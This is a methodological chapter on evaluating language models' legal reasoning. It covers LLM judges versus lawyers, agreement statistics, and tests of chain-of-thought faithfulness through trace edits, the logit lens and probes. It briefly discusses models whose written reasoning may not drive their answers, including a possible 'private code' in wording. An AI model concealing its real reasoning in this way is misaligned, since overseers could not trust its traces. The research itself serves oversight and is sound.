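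## Deciding whether lawyers or language models do the scoring

Matching a model's reasons with an expert's takes enough legal knowledge to notice, for example, that an arbitrator's discretion does not let a platform rewrite its terms. Lawyers have that knowledge, but they are slow. The legal experts who worked with Namazov and colleagues needed about an hour per human rights decision in a training round. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) compared model-written reasons with those of the European Court of Human Rights, using seven models, six experimental conditions and 13 test cases. If each model answered every case once in each condition, there were 546 texts. At an hour each, one lawyer would need more than three months to score them. The study instead used an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's output.

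LLM judges are cheap. In *GreekBarBench*, Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues (2025) used one to score 13 models' answers to Greek bar exam questions and spent less than $60 in total.

Lawyers also disagree with one another. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams on the German scale of 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average.

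Lawyers' mistakes partly cancel out when we average their scores. But an LLM judge that accepts a wrong reason about an arbitrator's discretion will probably accept it in every trace that gives it, so scoring more traces won't remove the error.

### Cohen's kappa

*Cohen's kappa*, the chance-corrected measure of agreement between two scorers, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the proportion of items on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category.

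Suppose that two lawyers read 100 traces and record whether each one states the legal test:

| | Second lawyer: yes | Second lawyer: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First lawyer: yes** | 93 | 3 |
| **First lawyer: no** | 3 | 1 |

They agree on 94 traces, so $p_o = 0.94$. Each of them answers "yes" 96% of the time, so chance alone would produce

$$p_e = 0.96^2 + 0.04^2 = 0.9232, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.94 - 0.9232}{1 - 0.9232} \approx 0.22.$$

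If they had instead agreed on 47 "yes" and 47 "no" answers, with the same six disagreements, $p_e$ would be 0.50 and kappa 0.88.

Almost every trace in the first sample states the test, so two people who answered "yes" without reading would agree just as often as the lawyers did. Too few traces omit the test to show whether the lawyers would notice an omission, so the low value doesn't mean that they were careless.

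### GPT-5.4 on freedom of expression cases

The researchers behind *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* ran into this problem with real data. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of human rights cases, averaging about 5,000 words, and asked it to predict whether the state had violated freedom of expression and to explain why. They tried three prompts:

- The plain prompt asked for an assessment under the court's standards.
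- The expert prompt set out the court's four usual steps, ending with whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society (the proportionality analysis).
- For the guide prompt, GPT-5.4 first worked out its own steps from the court's official guide to the article.

Three senior law students, trained in the court's case law and supervised by an expert, scored 60 responses covering 22 of the 30 cases. They read the responses in pairs next to the court's own assessment. For each of the four steps, they recorded whether it was present and rated its comprehensiveness compared with the court's from 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step. They also rated the conciseness of the whole response from 1 to 5. Three LLM judges (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) used the same rubric.

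| Students' score / judges' score | Plain prompt | Expert prompt | Guide prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps present | 96% / 92% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 99% |
| Comprehensiveness | 3.95 / 3.61 | 4.45 / 4.13 | 4.22 / 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 3.87 / 3.83 | 4.38 / 4.49 | 4.10 / 3.92 |
| Correct predictions | 82% | 77% | 77% |

GPT-5.4 nearly always followed the court's structure, even with the plain prompt, but the researchers call its analysis "substantively shallow". Comprehensiveness scores of around 4 out of 5 don't obviously support that. The researchers' close reading of individual cases is better evidence.

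In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, prison staff had withheld internet printouts that a prisoner's family had sent. With the expert prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that this was unlawful, but then moved on to the next step as if it had been lawful. The court always reaches a firm conclusion on lawfulness. GPT-5.4 also missed the practical reason the restriction was proportionate, which was that staff could not reasonably check large numbers of printouts for hidden messages. The court accepted that the restriction was lawful because neither side disputed it. GPT-5.4 had not received the parties' arguments, so part of the mismatch was unavoidable.

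The expert prompt's failure to improve predictions is hard to interpret. The court found a violation in 77% of the cases, so a program that always predicted a violation would have done as well as GPT-5.4 with the expert or guide prompt. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 got one more case right than that program would have. Across the 60 responses, comprehensiveness had almost no correlation with a correct prediction (0.08).

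Another weakness of the comparison is that the last step of the expert prompt, as printed in the paper, is backwards. It tells the model to predict a violation if the interference was necessary and no violation if it was not. GPT-5.4 would have got most cases wrong by following this instruction, so either it didn't follow it or the mistake is only in the printed version. We can't tell how a correct prompt would have affected accuracy.

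### Consistent judges and noisy annotators

The students were unanimous in 229 of 240 decisions about whether a step was present, and pairs of students agreed 97% of the time. Yet Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two people, was only 0.14 because nearly every step was present. On comprehensiveness, 87% of pairs of scores were within one point of each other, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09.

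The LLM judges agreed with each other much more on comprehensiveness, with an alpha of 0.41. But their correlations with the students' average score were only 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. The researchers conclude that the judges are reliable but not valid, because they share a pattern of scoring that differs from human judgement.

That may be right, but the numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the students' average is itself a noisy target. If we treat alpha as the reliability of one student's score, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of three:

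$$\frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23$$

Even a perfect judge would then have a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.23} \approx 0.48$ with the average, and GPT-5.5's 0.33 is not so far below that. The judges were also inconsistent on conciseness, with an alpha of 0.08. They matched the students on 96% to 98% of decisions about whether a step was present, but a judge that always answered "yes" would have done about equally well.

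More worryingly, the students and the language-model judges disagreed about which step was weakest. The students found the proportionality analysis weakest with all three prompts, while the judges gave their lowest scores to the step on legitimate aims with two of the three. The researchers warn that the judges overrate proportionality, the hardest step. Averaging the three judges' scores would not correct this error, since they share it.

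It is also hard to say which group is stricter. An earlier abstract of *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* described the human scores as stricter overall, but in the full paper the students were slightly more generous on comprehensiveness. But both groups ranked the prompts in the same order.

### Passages extracted to explain a prediction

Namazov and colleagues also compared LLM judges with a lawyer, but on extracted passages instead of written reasoning, so their results are only indirect evidence about scoring reasoning traces.

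They used two extraction methods to explain the predictions of LEGAL-BERT, a small classifier trained on legal text. The first, MaRC, learns to find a small set of connected words that preserves the prediction when all other words are hidden, and weakens it when removed. The second, ISR, tries several ways of scoring word importance and several passage lengths for each case, then keeps the combination that selects the words whose removal changes the prediction most.

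To measure faithfulness, let $p(z)$ be the classifier's confidence in its original prediction when it reads only the text $z$. If $x$ is the full text, the loss of confidence is $D(z) = \max(0,\, p(x) - p(z))$. For extracted passages $R$, with $x \setminus R$ as the remaining text and $\varnothing$ as a fully masked text, the two measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{D(x \setminus R)}{D(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{D(R)}{D(\varnothing)}.$$

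Comprehensiveness is high if the classifier loses confidence without the passages. Sufficiency is high if it stays confident with nothing else to read.

To measure plausibility, one legal expert (Expert A) highlighted passages in ten cases, knowing that the court had found a violation. A second (Expert B) then read 30 documents, each containing only the passages that Expert A, MaRC or ISR had selected from one case. For each document, Expert B decided whether the passages together supported a finding of violation and whether they were enough to reach that finding.

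| | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cases in which the passages failed both of Expert B's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| Random words | 0.25 | 0.45 | Not assessed |

Both methods often cut a passage off mid-sentence and left out the fact that mattered. Expert A chose whole paragraphs or long, unbroken extracts, which Expert B found far more sufficient. MaRC's advantage in faithfulness also depends on the measure. When the researchers removed equal shares of the text and retrained the classifier, ISR did better than MaRC, but neither was the best.

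The LLM judges were Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2, all much weaker than current models. Llama agreed most with Expert B, with a kappa of 0.40 on sufficiency and 0.29 on support, values usually called "fair". However, with 30 documents the 95% confidence intervals ran from 0.05 to 0.71 and from −0.04 to 0.60, so the true agreement could be negligible or substantial. Showing Llama four of Expert B's decisions as examples lowered its kappa to 0.30 and 0.12. No second lawyer scored the 30 documents, so we also don't know how closely another lawyer would agree with Expert B.

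Kappa also does not measure the reasons for a decision, so matching verdicts count as complete agreement even when the explanations differ. Expert B dismissed ISR's fragments from *Malayevy v. Russia* as "random words". Gemma reached the same verdict, but its explanation was that the fragments described a property dispute unrelated to private or family life.

### Essays on Taiwanese family law

In *Unpacking Legal Reasoning in LLMs* (Yu, Huang and Shao, 2025), four models answered six essay questions on marriage, adoption and inheritance, adapted from Taiwanese exams. A law professor and a law student scored each complete answer from 0 to 10 without knowing which model or prompt had produced it. Their rubric covered the issues identified, the accuracy of the law and the clarity of the reasoning.

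| | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | Gain according to the student | Gain according to the professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 6.50 | 9.17 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.12 | 8.04 | 2.83 | 1.00 |
| Grok 3 | 6.25 | 8.08 | 2.17 | 1.50 |
| Copilot | 5.83 | 7.42 | 2.00 | 1.17 |

Chain-of-thought raised every model's average, but the method included human help that ordinary prompting doesn't. The model answered a series of smaller questions, and a person confirmed or corrected each answer before the next question. The model then wrote the essay from the checked steps. Some of the gain must be due to that person's legal knowledge, but the study can't show how much.

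Even with this help, legal mistakes remained. In one question, a couple registers a divorce with forged witness signatures, and the husband remarries and dies. Gemini's direct answer treated the divorce as valid and cited a provision on fraud. Its chain-of-thought answer correctly stated that the divorce lacked a required formality and that the second marriage was void. But it left out required statutes, including the rules on children born outside marriage, and overgeneralised the law of inheritance.

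The professor's and student's scores had correlations of 0.72 to 0.85, yet the student's scores showed a larger gain for every model, almost three times as large for Gemini. Correlation does not measure whether one scorer is consistently more generous, so researchers should also report the average difference between scorers.

### Evidence in favour of LLM judges

Other legal studies have found much closer agreement between LLM judges and lawyers, and a detailed rubric seems to help. When GPT and Gemini models scored answers using Lee and colleagues' issue trees, they reached an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74 with lawyers, compared with 0.87 between the two groups of lawyers. The LLM judges also agreed with one another more when they scored each issue separately than when they gave a single score from 0 to 10. They were still too lenient and often accepted a legal concept that only resembled the right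 one.

Chlapanis and colleagues had lawyers mark the essential words in each reference answer. With these marks, GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with the lawyers on how models compare rose from 0.72 to 0.86, on a measure with a maximum of 1. Two lawyers agreed with each other at 0.85. Gemma-3-27B's agreement with the lawyers fell from 0.82 to 0.75 when it used the marked answers, so a rubric that improves one model's judging may not suit another.

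In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three legally trained annotators compared pairs of traces for 500 questions. They agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.615, and an LLM judge agreed with their combined verdict at a kappa of 0.756. The higher figure doesn't show that the judge is better than a person, because a combined verdict is less noisy than any single annotator's.

*BriefMe* (2025) reports an even more favourable result for LLM scoring of legal arguments. A qualified reviewer rated how fair the scores were and gave the LLM judge 4.6 and 4.9 out of 5 on two tasks, higher than every human assessor's ratings. But the reviewer was one of the researchers, and the judge's written justifications may have made its scores more persuasive.

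Nagl and colleagues ran the most useful test for a study of traces, because they separated answers written by people from those written by models. Three reviewers independently graded each of 45 answers to German legal problems without knowing the source. GPT-5.4-mini's scores correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76, with a kappa of 0.60 on whether an answer passed.

They then applied the test from *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It removes one reviewer $j$ at a time and compares both that reviewer and the LLM judge with the remaining reviewers. For each answer, the reviewer or the judge gets a win for being at least as close to the others. If $\bar{d}_j$ is the reviewer's win rate minus the judge's, $s_j$ the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ the number of answers, the test statistic is

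$$t_j = \frac{\bar{d}_j - \varepsilon}{s_j / \sqrt{n}}.$$

The margin $\varepsilon$, which Nagl and colleagues set at 0.15, allows for the judge's lower cost. The judge beats reviewer $j$ if $\bar{d}_j$ is significantly below the margin, and passes if it beats at least half of the reviewers.

GPT-5.4-mini beat three of the five reviewers on answers written by people, some of whom had used AI, but none on answers written by models, where its correlation with the reviewers fell to 0.64. The other five judges also did worse on model-written answers. This result is provisional because there were only 15 such answers, and small samples make the test hard to pass. Still, traces are also written by models, so good results on students' essays are not enough to justify using a judge to score traces.

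### A scoring procedure

The researcher should first train at least two lawyers on the same rubric, with separate questions about the fact, the rule and the direction of each pair of reasons. The four experts who wrote the guidelines for Namazov and colleagues worked through practice cases in batches of three, four, two and three, discussing their disagreements and revising the instructions after each batch. The researcher should leave practice cases out of the results. In the main study, the lawyers should score independently, and the researcher should save their scores before any discussion.

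Lawyers scoring the texts should not know which model or prompt produced them. Headings such as "preliminary judgement" in metacognitive traces can reveal the prompt even after names are removed. The researcher can remove these headings, put all texts in the same format and mix in some explanations by lawyers. An LLM judge should receive the same disguised texts.

Next, the lawyers score a sample for testing the judge. It should include every prompt and label and plenty of flawed traces, so that kappa can distinguish careful scoring from automatic approval. Nagl and colleagues cite a recommendation of 50 to 100 items per reviewer for the alternative annotator test, but their own reviewers scored between 7 and 21. If the lawyers can't all score the same items, the researcher can use the version of the test in *AltRA-Test* (2026). Before testing the judge, the researcher should finish adjusting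 its prompt on other texts and choose at least one judge from a different company than the model under test.

Researchers can then compare the judge's agreement with each lawyer to the lawyers' agreement with each other for each rubric question. If a judge can detect whether a trace mentions a foreign location but is too lenient when deciding whether it applies the right rule, lawyers should keep the second task. None of these studies tested a judge on metacognitive traces, which need a separate check because a judge might credit reasons that the model later withdraws.

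If the judge's errors are known, the researcher can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating two rates from the human-scored sample. For matching reasons, these are the share of true matches that the judge accepts, $q_1$, and the share of non-matches that it rejects, $q_0$. If the judge accepts a proportion $p$ of all pairs, the standard estimate of the true proportion is

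$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose a lenient judge accepts 60% of pairs, with $q_1 = 0.95$ and $q_0 = 0.70$. The corrected figure is $0.30 / 0.65$, or about 46%. This correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate in the sample and in the remaining texts, so $q_1$ and $q_0$ need to be estimated separately for each prompt. The confidence interval should reflect the limited size of both the sample and the remaining set.

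The final report should give the lawyers' scores, the model judge's scores on the same texts, and the model judge's raw and corrected scores on the remaining texts. If the lawyers and the model judge rank the prompts differently, the researcher should use the lawyers' ranking, or have the lawyers score more traces if their sample is too small to settle the ranking.

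## Testing whether the label depends on the written steps

A trace can match every reason on a lawyer's list and still have had no effect on the label. To test for an effect, a researcher keeps the clause the same, changes the trace, and has the model answer again from the changed text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four edits that later studies have adapted: cutting the trace short, inserting an error into it, paraphrasing it, or replacing it with filler. They tested these edits on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, using a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The model wrote 100 traces for each question, averaging four sentences each.

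That experiment and the later ones with edited traces tested models on mathematics, science and general knowledge, not legal classification, so applying their results to law is an extrapolation.

### The four edits

Suppose a model has written this trace for the San Francisco clause:

> 1. The clause makes arbitration binding, so the consumer cannot go to court.
> 2. The arbitration takes place outside the consumer's country.
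> 3. The arbitrator may decide by discretion instead of law.
> 4. This creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment.
> 5. The clause is therefore unfair.

The researcher cuts the trace short by keeping only the opening sentences, then adds "FINAL LABEL:" and lets the model complete the line. Lanham and colleagues started with an empty trace and repeated the test after adding each sentence. If the model answers "unfair" after sentence 1 and never changes its answer, sentences 2 to 5 look like post-hoc rationalisation, but the model can still read the clause and may have taken the foreign location into account before writing about it. A changed label is also ambiguous, because a model that has to answer in the middle of an argument may just guess. Sentence 5 needs separate treatment because it contains the words "the clause is therefore unfair", so the model only has to copy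 the answer.

For the error edit, Lanham and colleagues had another model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one example, a percentage in a word problem was changed from 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%, but 6% was not among the options, and it chose 4.67%. The equivalent here is to change sentence 2 to "The arbitration takes place in the consumer's own country." If the label stays "unfair", it may not depend on the trace. But the model may also have used the clause's mention of San Francisco to correct the mistake, as a careful reader would, or the arbitrator's discretion may have been enough to make the clause unfair. An error is therefore a useful test only if it should change the label, which here means reversing all three reasons.

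The researcher also needs to let the model continue from the same point without an error, since random sampling alone will change some labels. Someone should also check that the errors are plausible mistakes. Lanham and colleagues estimated that at least 80% of theirs were, so up to a fifth may not have been.

Paraphrasing a trace tests whether its wording carries information that a reader can't see, since a model could in principle use punctuation or word choice as a private code. Lanham and colleagues had another model reword the beginning of each trace without seeing the question. This edit can't indicate post-hoc rationalisation by itself, because the label will stay the same whether the model uses the meaning of the trace or ignores the trace completely. The edit works better as a control. If harmless rewording changes as many labels as inserted errors do, the errors changed labels for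 some reason other than being wrong. When a paraphrase does change the label, the cause is more likely to be a change in legal meaning, such as "may" for "must", than a private code, so a lawyer should read the paraphrases.

The filler test replaces the whole trace with dots. If the label stays the same, the model did not need the trace's content, though it may have used that content when available and reached the same label another way without it. The extra tokens could also allow unwritten computation, although Lanham and colleagues tried rows of dots of many lengths and found no gain in accuracy. Long rows slightly lowered accuracy on some tasks, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text, so a changed label may only reflect the unfamiliar input. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole trace with a single "..." because earlier evidence indicated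 that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements.

With a metacognitive trace, the researcher has to edit each stage separately, because the provisional label would otherwise survive most of these changes.

### Results for the original model

Lanham and colleagues summarised each test with one number, the area over the curve. Let $m(t)$ be the share of traces for which the model gives its original answer when the edit leaves only a fraction $t$ of the original trace in place before the cut or the error. Then

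$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(t)\, dt.$$

A value of 0 means that the edits never changed the answer, and higher values mean that the answer depended more on the trace.

| Questions | AOC, trace cut short | AOC, error inserted | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
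| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time in algebra, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Paraphrasing the trace made almost no difference to accuracy.

On the logic questions, writing a trace barely improved accuracy, yet the answers depended on the trace more than in any other task except algebra. So a lack of improvement doesn't show that the model ignored its trace. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) also found only weak or inconsistent links between unfaithfulness and correct answers in mathematics and questions that combine several facts.

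Editing a trace one sentence at a time can help distinguish the steps it presents as support for its answer from the steps the answer depends on. If the label for the San Francisco clause depended mainly on an opening sentence such as "This clause concerns arbitration", replacing the whole trace with filler might well change the label. The researcher would correctly conclude that the trace mattered, but would not see that the label depended mainly on that sentence rather than on the stated reasons.

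Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a trace more often than one with 175 billion, probably because the larger model could more often answer without its written steps. Current models can surely do the same with many consumer clauses. Lanham and colleagues suggest choosing a less capable model where faithful reasoning is important, but in legal work such a model may get the law wrong.

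### When 90 of 100 labels come early

A researcher might keep only the first fifth of the trace for each of 100 clauses and find that the model already gives its final label for 90 of them. In those 90 cases, a reason that appears only later in the trace may still be a good legal reason, but the model did not need to write it down to reach the label. In the other ten, the later text probably made a difference, although some of those labels may have changed by chance.

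We can conclude much less about the first fifth of the trace. If the model also gives 88 of the final labels with no trace, the opening sentences had little effect. If it gives only 55, most of the trace's effect on the labels came from those sentences, and the task may have required only a short trace.

The 90 matches could come from a default answer. About nine in ten clauses in the CLAUDETTE contracts are fair. Suppose the model's final labels are "fair" for 90 clauses and "unfair" for ten, and it outputs "fair" whenever the researcher interrupts its reasoning. The interrupted answers will match the final labels 90 times, even though the later text determined every "unfair" label. The researcher should therefore report the match rate for each label separately.

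A label the model reaches early can be correct and well reasoned, and Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the fact can still be faithful. It helps to split the clauses by difficulty, for instance by whether two lawyers agreed on the label. If early labels are common only on the easy clauses, the model may still depend on its written steps for the hard ones.

Early answers are weak evidence that a particular trace is unfaithful. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on five collections of traces already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. For Qwen3, the early-answer test had an average balanced accuracy of about 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5. It scored 0.70 on logic and 0.72 on misconceptions, but only 0.51 on difficult biology questions.

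### Edits with a known right answer

Researchers who insert errors into the written steps can't be certain whether the label should change. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided this problem by choosing tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into the answer. In a chemistry task, for example, the model fills in a checklist of true-or-false items and then adds up the marks. If someone changes one item, only one total is correct.

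A legal version might use a checklist of three questions: is the arbitration compulsory, does it take place abroad, and can the arbitrator ignore the law? Any "yes" makes the clause unfair. If the researcher changes all three answers to "no", a model that follows its checklist has to answer "fair".

Somov and colleagues tested 12 openly downloadable models on grading, fact-checking, statements about tables and tracing computer code. They measured how often a model's answer followed from its own steps, then how often it did so both before and after the edit. In fact-checking, the averages were 70% and 46%. The drop was 18 to 24 percentage points on three of the tasks and seven points on the fourth.

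The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the largest drop. In code tracing, 74% of its answers followed from its own steps, but only 16% were consistent both before and after the edit. It could evidently work out the result from the code itself. A model could do the same with a consumer clause, because the clause usually contains everything needed for the label.

Models also followed edits that introduced errors into correct steps more often than edits that corrected wrong ones. A lawyer who corrects the trace and runs the model again may therefore still get the wrong label.

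A model may ignore an edit for reasons other than disregarding its written steps. For example, it may struggle to apply the rule, or it may notice that the edited step contradicts the original text. To test the first explanation, Somov and colleagues let eight of the models pass the steps to a software tool that applied the rule for them. The gap then fell below three points in most cases, and they conclude that it came largely from difficulty with the computation. But with the tool, a model only has to copy the edited checklist, so the result shows that it can read the edit, not that it would follow the edit when making the decision itself. In code tracing, by contrast, they attribute the capable models' failures to bypassing the steps.

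To handle contradictions between the steps and the original text, some models were told explicitly that the steps might have been altered and took priority. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of labels consistent with the edited steps from 52% to 63% in grading but lowered it from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. Training the models to follow edited steps worked better, though it hardly helped in fact-checking.

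### Following the answer inside the model

Edits treat the model as a closed box. With an openly downloadable model, the researcher can also look at its hidden states and estimate which label it is leaning towards. The simplest tool is the *logit lens*:

$$P = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot \mathrm{LN}(h))$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state at the end of a sentence, taken from one of the layers. $\mathrm{LN}$ is the normalisation that the model applies to its final hidden state, which rescales the numbers to a standard range. The matrix $W$ turns the result into one score $z_i$ for each token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

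$$\mathrm{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A language model normally converts its internal state into scores for possible next tokens only after its last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the state at an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last.

At the end of a sentence, the model is about to write another sentence, so "fair" and "unfair" both have tiny probabilities. Adding "FINAL LABEL:" to a copy of the trace and reading the hidden state there works better. Using A and B as labels also helps, because some models split "unfair" into two tokens.

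Earlier layers may also store information in a form that $W$ does not fit. Wang, He and colleagues use a variant called the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies $h$ by a matrix $J$ that estimates how a change at that layer usually affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones.

The *commitment step* is the earliest sentence after which the decoded answer no longer changes. If $a_i$ is the answer decoded after sentence $i$ and $a_n$ is the answer after the last sentence, it is

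$$c = \min\{\, i : a_j = a_n \text{ for all } j \ge i \,\}.$$

Suppose the answers after five sentences are "unfair", "fair", "fair", "unfair" and "unfair". The final label first appears after sentence 1, but the commitment step is sentence 4. A researcher who checked only the answer after sentence 1 would count this as an early answer and miss the switch to "fair" and back. Starting the count at zero, before the first sentence, also identifies cases in which the model didn't need the trace to reach its label.

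### Early commitment in reasoning models

The two most detailed recent studies of commitment use methods other than the logit lens. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an *attention probe*, a small classifier that predicts the model's final answer from the hidden states of all the tokens so far. Simpler probes that read only one token's hidden state performed little better than chance. This is a reason for caution about the logit lens, which also reads one token at a time.

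They compared the probe with forced early answers and with a second language model that read the trace and reported whether the first model had settled on an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly factual questions, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's answers long before the second model could. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence in one answer was at least 90% from the beginning and never fell below that. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change.

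On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved at almost the same rate. The average difference was 0.012, compared with 0.417 on the easier questions. For another model, GPT-OSS, the difference was 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.435 on the easier questions, so a good deal of early commitment remained on hard questions.

A model that goes through the alternatives after settling on an answer may be checking it, much as a lawyer would, so Boppana and colleagues' term for the early-commitment pattern, "performative", may wrongly suggest pretence. They also looked at moments when a trace backtracked or announced a sudden realisation. In their summary, they report that these occurred almost exclusively in traces with large changes in the probe's prediction. The counts for DeepSeek-R1 show a less stark difference, with 0.045 such moments per step in ordinary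 traces and 0.020 in those with high confidence throughout. A phrase like "wait, let me reconsider" is therefore some evidence of uncertainty, but far from proof.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after every sentence and recorded the model's confidence in its answer, $p_i$. They define the *commitment boundary* as the sentence with the largest increase:

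$$i^* = \arg\max_i\, (p_i - p_{i-1})$$

This may not be the same sentence as the commitment step, though the two should usually be close in their data because confidence tended to jump once and stay high. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the trace for that model, depending on the task, but only 13% to 23% for Gemma 4. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty, while Boppana and colleagues put more weight on difficulty. Either way, figures for one model and task are a poor guide to those for another.

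In many traces, the model reached other answers with fairly high confidence before the boundary and then dropped them. Scalena and colleagues take this as a sign that the early part of the trace affects the final answer, and they tested this by changing numbers in mathematical traces. gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 27% of runs when they changed half the numbers before the boundary, and in 72% when they changed half the numbers after it.

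They describe the later sentences as having little to no impact on the answer, yet changing numbers in those sentences altered 28% of the answers. A model can therefore evidently depend on sentences it doesn't need. The comparison is also uneven, because the model could still read the intact earlier sentences when they changed the later ones, but they removed everything after the boundary when they changed the earlier ones.

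The sample of traces excludes every question that the model answered correctly without a trace, and every question where the trace raised the model's confidence by less than 0.5. The results therefore describe problems on which the trace clearly helped. This matters for law because if a model can label the San Francisco clause at once, its commitment step would be zero and such a sample would exclude the clause.

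Developers may be able to train models to write less after they commit to an answer. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) gave no reward to traces with a lot of text after that point, which reduced such text by 11% to 100% across four tasks and two types of model. Penalising traces for length alone made the problem worse. A trace without this extra text would be quicker for a lawyer to read, but the remaining reasons would still need testing.

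### Information the model has but may not use

A probe that finds an answer in the hidden states shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. A trained probe can pick out whatever its training rewards, including details that don't affect the next token.

In *Peeking Inside LLMs*, Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026) found that Llama-8b predicted Indian bail decisions with 54.84% accuracy, barely better than guessing. They then trained a small classifier to read the model's internal states at the first token of its answer and predict whether the answer was correct. Reversing the answers that the classifier predicted were wrong raised accuracy to 74.85%. The internal states must have held information about the right decision that the model did not use in its answer. But the classifier was trained on thousands of decided cases, so it may have found patterns in the case descriptions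 that played no part in the model's decision.

A probe that predicts "unfair" after the first sentence may be detecting that the clause is about arbitration, a topic that usually leads to that label, rather than an early commitment to the label itself. The logit lens is less prone to this problem because it isn't trained, but later layers can still override the prediction it reads from an earlier layer.

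To show that the model uses the information, the researcher has to change it. One method is to copy the hidden state from a run on a fair clause into the same position in the run on the San Francisco clause. If this changes the label to "fair", but copying a state from another unfair clause does not, the hidden state at that position influences the label.

### The phrases behind a legal judgment

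The tests so far examined the trace and how the model's answer changed. In *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead measured which phrases in a case pushed a model towards its judgment, and had people with legal knowledge decide whether those phrases should have influenced it.

In one case, Andy and Bob argue with Charlie. Andy chases Charlie with an axe and bites him, causing a slight injury. Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. Asked to name Andy's crime, SaulLM-7B, a small model trained on legal text, correctly answers "assault".

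Two senior legal experts picked ten informative phrases from each case, and a group of 16 experts and volunteers sorted them as relevant, irrelevant or forbidden. For Andy's crime, "chased", "with an axe", "bit" and "slightly injured" are relevant, while "morning" and "had an argument" are irrelevant. The phrases about Bob, such as "with a shovel" and "death", are forbidden because they should not affect the judgment on Andy.

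The researchers then hid every possible combination of the ten phrases, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ versions of the case, and recorded a score $v$ for how strongly the model favoured "assault" in each. From these scores they calculated *interactions*. An AND interaction is the effect that a set of phrases $S$ has only when all of them are present:

$$I_S^{\text{AND}} = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, v_{\text{and}}(T)$$

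$v_{\text{and}}(T)$ is the part of the score assigned to AND effects when only the phrases in $T$ are visible. For two phrases, the AND interaction is the score with both, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither. If these scores are 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, the interaction is $2.5 - 1 - 0.5 + 0 = 1$. An OR interaction is the effect of having at least one phrase from a set.

An AND interaction counts as reliable if it includes a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. For an OR interaction, the reliable part is the proportion of its phrases that are relevant. With $R_S$ as the reliable part of each interaction $I_S$, the overall measure is

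$$s^{\text{reliable}} = \frac{\sum_S |R_S|}{\sum_S |I_S|},$$

where the sums include both kinds.

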